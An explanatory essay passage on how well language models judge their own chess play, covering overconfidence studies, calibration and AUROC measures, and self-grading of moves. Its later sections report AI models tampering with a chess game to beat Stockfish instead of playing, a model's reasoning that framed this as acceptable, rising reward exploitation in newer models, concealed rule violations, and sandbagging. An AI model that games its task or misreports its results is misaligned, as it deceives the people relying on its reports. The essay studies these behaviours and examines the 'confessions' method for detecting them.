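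A tournament reported in *ChessArena* (2025) is better evidence that language models of that year had trouble keeping a game going. Maia-1100, a network that imitates human players rated about 1100, won the tournament without losing a game. OpenAI's o3 came second and lost 13 games, six of them by forfeit. A small Qwen model trained on chess lost no games when it was given a list of legal moves, but without the list it lost nine, all by forfeit and after an average of six moves.

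Chatbots have improved a lot at chess since then. Bhaskar and colleagues rated three frontier models from 2026 between about 1800 and 2200 on the Lichess scale. If one of these models claimed it would easily beat the Atari, it would probably be right, but it might still produce the claim as ChatGPT did in 2025, without drawing on any information about its own strength.

Bad play can also come from the software around a model. OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done poorly in a set of unfamiliar computer games and traced much of its confusion to the test's settings. One setting discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the surrounding software also affects Copilot's promise to remember previous moves. A chatbot's ability to keep such a promise depends partly on what the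 software passes back to it, and the model may have no information about that.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* reports that some critics called Caruso's comparison unfair because a chatbot isn't a chess program. That is a fair objection to treating the games as a contest between technologies, but a chatbot that isn't built for chess still shouldn't predict an easy win.

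### Predicting a score, then estimating it afterwards

Ash Minhas, an IBM manager whom Hong interviewed, attributes the boasting to training. He says developers reward chatbots for sounding helpful and confident because people wouldn't use a system that said "I'm not sure". That may not be the whole explanation, since such training should lead all chatbots to overrate themselves. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* that most did, but not all.

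In three of their experiments, people and chatbots first did a short practice round and learned the correct answers. They then predicted how many items they would get right in the main round, completed it without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right.

The first task was to identify 20 quick sketches, as in the game Pictionary. The second was 22 trivia questions, each asking whether a true number was higher or lower than a given one. The third was 30 similar questions about an unnamed university, based on data that nobody could look up online. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each experiment. Each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and each set of questions 100 times.

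| Task | Player | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
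| University (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

The most extreme result was Gemini's on the sketches: it identified about one of the 20, but afterward estimated that it had identified more than 14, even more than it had predicted beforehand. On the trivia questions, it got fewer right than the 11 expected from guessing, but estimated that it had answered 16.5 correctly.

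ChatGPT's estimates of its score on the trivia questions were wrong in a different way. They varied much less from run to run than the score did, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 compared with about 2, so they can't have followed the score closely.

Claude Sonnet was the only chatbot that wasn't overconfident. It underestimated its trivia score both before and after the task, and its prediction on the university questions was nearly right. It also scored highest on both sets. This fits research on people, whose confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does, so they tend to overrate themselves on hard tasks and underrate themselves on easy ones. If the same is true of chatbots, they may overrate their chess partly because chess was hard for them.

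Averages can hide errors that cancel out. People's average trivia prediction was almost exactly right, for instance, but only because some were much too optimistic and others much too pessimistic. Cash and colleagues therefore also calculated

calibration error = average of |estimated score − actual score|

The error in people's trivia predictions was 3.5 questions. Haiku's was 2.5 before the task and 2.1 afterwards, and its error on the university questions also fell, from 4.0 to 3.6. Sonnet's error fell on the trivia questions but rose on the other two tasks. Gemini's rose on all three tasks, and ChatGPT's rose from 1.5 to 3.7 on the sketches.

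Haiku twice adjusted its expectations afterwards and Sonnet did so once, while people's error on the trivia questions didn't improve. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, therefore oversimplifies when it reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust. People weren't generally better judges than the chatbots, which had smaller errors in 13 of 24 comparisons and larger ones in seven. Those comparisons cover all five experiments, two of which were about predicting outside events.

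Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on how the task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have nothing equivalent. This would explain why ChatGPT and Gemini failed to adjust, but it fits Haiku's results less well. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to what newer ones would do.

### Knowing which answers are shaky

A model that overrates its overall performance may still be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

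Suppose a chess model gives three good moves confidence ratings of 90%, 80% and 60%, and gives a blunder 70%. Two of the three good moves are rated above the blunder, so the AUROC is 2/3, or 0.67. The model's average confidence is 75%, exactly the share of its moves that were good, so its calibration looks perfect. But a reader who took the lowest rating as a warning would have doubted the 60% move, which was good, instead of the blunder.

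On the sketches, ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.76, close to the people's 0.79. The chatbots' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 for Haiku to 0.65 for Sonnet on the trivia questions, and from 0.52 to 0.58 on the university questions. Haiku estimated its total trivia score fairly well, but its confidence in individual answers didn't help separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A chess student would usually benefit more from knowing which moves to distrust than from knowing how the game went overall.

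### Can a language model grade its own moves?

No published study appears to have asked a language model to rate its own chess moves and compared the ratings with an engine's. A researcher could do this simply by asking the model, after a game, to label each of its moves as good, an inaccuracy, a mistake or a blunder, and then checking the labels against Stockfish.

Bhaskar and colleagues came close to testing whether GPT-5.6 Sol could judge its own play without help. They had it grade chess analyses, including its own, but gave it Stockfish's best lines.

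Studies of how well models evaluate positions suggest that they would find it difficult to judge their own play. The Lichess blog post *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?* summarizes several. In one, models chose the evaluation of a position from five options between −400 and +400 centipawns. GPT-5 with extended thinking was right about two times in five, compared with one in five for guessing. The same model found the best move in 77% of short tactical puzzles, so it could evidently find many good moves without being able to score the position accurately.

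Another study in the post tested whether evaluations were consistent by rotating positions without pawns by 90 degrees, which leaves the relations between the pieces unchanged. ChatGPT, without extended thinking, changed its evaluation by about 25 pawns.

Grading a move with numbers requires two evaluations, one for the best move and one for the move played. In the knight position from the first section, a model would have to evaluate the positions after h3 and after Ne7+ to find that h3 loses 700 centipawns. If either number can be off by several pawns, the difference between them is unreliable. A model might do better by comparing the two moves directly, as a human player would, and the experiment should allow for that.

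"I played my best" can mean that the moves were good or that the chatbot could not have played better. Even accurate grades would support only the first meaning. A chatbot could correctly label h3 a blunder but be unable to report accurately whether it could have found Ne7+.

### A win that came from tampering

The result of a game can mislead too, though it seems easier to report than the quality of the moves. In 2025 Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against the engine Stockfish, and some of them tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the wording of a task but not the intention behind it.

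*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the experiment. The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, tampered in a substantial fraction of trials without any suggestion that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which aren't reasoning models, tried to tamper only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work.

The visible reasoning was sometimes explicit. One widely quoted passage from o1-preview described its task as winning against a powerful engine, not necessarily winning fairly. A reader would need to see that passage to know how to interpret a later report of victory.

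A model that tampered with the game and then said "I won" would give a false impression of the chess, whether it had misunderstood the task or deliberately cheated. That difference does affect what the tampering reveals about the models. One could argue that they just followed their instructions, since they had been told to win and had almost no chance of doing so through normal play. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* makes the related point that the design sets honest play against achieving the goal. The results therefore describe what models do when they can't win honestly, and tampering may be much rarer in ordinary games.

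A reader can often spot an implausible win from the ratings. Suppose a model rated 2000 plays an engine rated 3500 on the same scale. By the Elo formula, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(1500 / 400)) = 0.00018

or about one point in every 5,600 games. A single reported win is then much more likely to come from tampering or a fault in the set-up than from good play. Replaying the moves from a record that the model can't alter would settle the question.

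The problem persists in newer models than those in Palisade's experiment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models from all the leading companies on tasks they could exploit. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased exploitation, as did greater reasoning effort. Standard countermeasures applied while the models were running reduced it but did not eliminate it. Most of the models showed only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, so readers might never see a remark as revealing as o1-preview's.

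The researchers couldn't determine why the training had this effect. The models may have learned to use exploits from tasks that rewarded them, or the training may encourage a style of reasoning that leads to exploits. Without access to the companies' training data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. In most of the test tasks, at least one model rarely used the exploit, so the behavior isn't inevitable.

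### Training models to admit shortcuts

When a model's reasoning is hidden, a user can still ask afterwards whether it took a shortcut. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called *confessions* for training models to answer honestly. After completing a task, the model is asked to report whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits changes the reward for its original answer.

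The table shows how this applies to a model that has tampered with a chess game and claimed a win. In this example, the rewards are invented and the tampering deceived the program that scored the game.

| Report afterwards | Reward for the game | Reward for the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I won by outplaying the engine." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "I tampered with the game." | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The model earns more for an honest report than a dishonest one, but it still gets the game reward for tampering. Confessions therefore help reveal shortcuts but don't by themselves discourage them. The method keeps the two rewards separate because deducting game points for each admission would give the model a reason to keep quiet.

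OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This is encouraging, but the figure is a share of all cases, not of violations. If a model broke the rules in 10 of 100 tests and concealed four of those violations, the figure would be 4%, even though the model had concealed 40% of its violations.

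A model also can't confess a fault it doesn't recognize. If a chess model plays h3 because it missed the fork, it has no shortcut to admit and may honestly report that it followed its instructions. Models can also make false admissions. As the previous section described, some honest models in *Did you lie?* wrongly said yes when asked about sandbagging.

The method also depends on the grader. A grader can check for signs of tampering, such as a position that no legal sequence of moves could have produced, but a weak move doesn't show whether the model was holding back. Without independent evidence of how well the model can play, the grader would have to reward whichever answer seemed more believable, and training would then teach the model to give believable answers about its effort.
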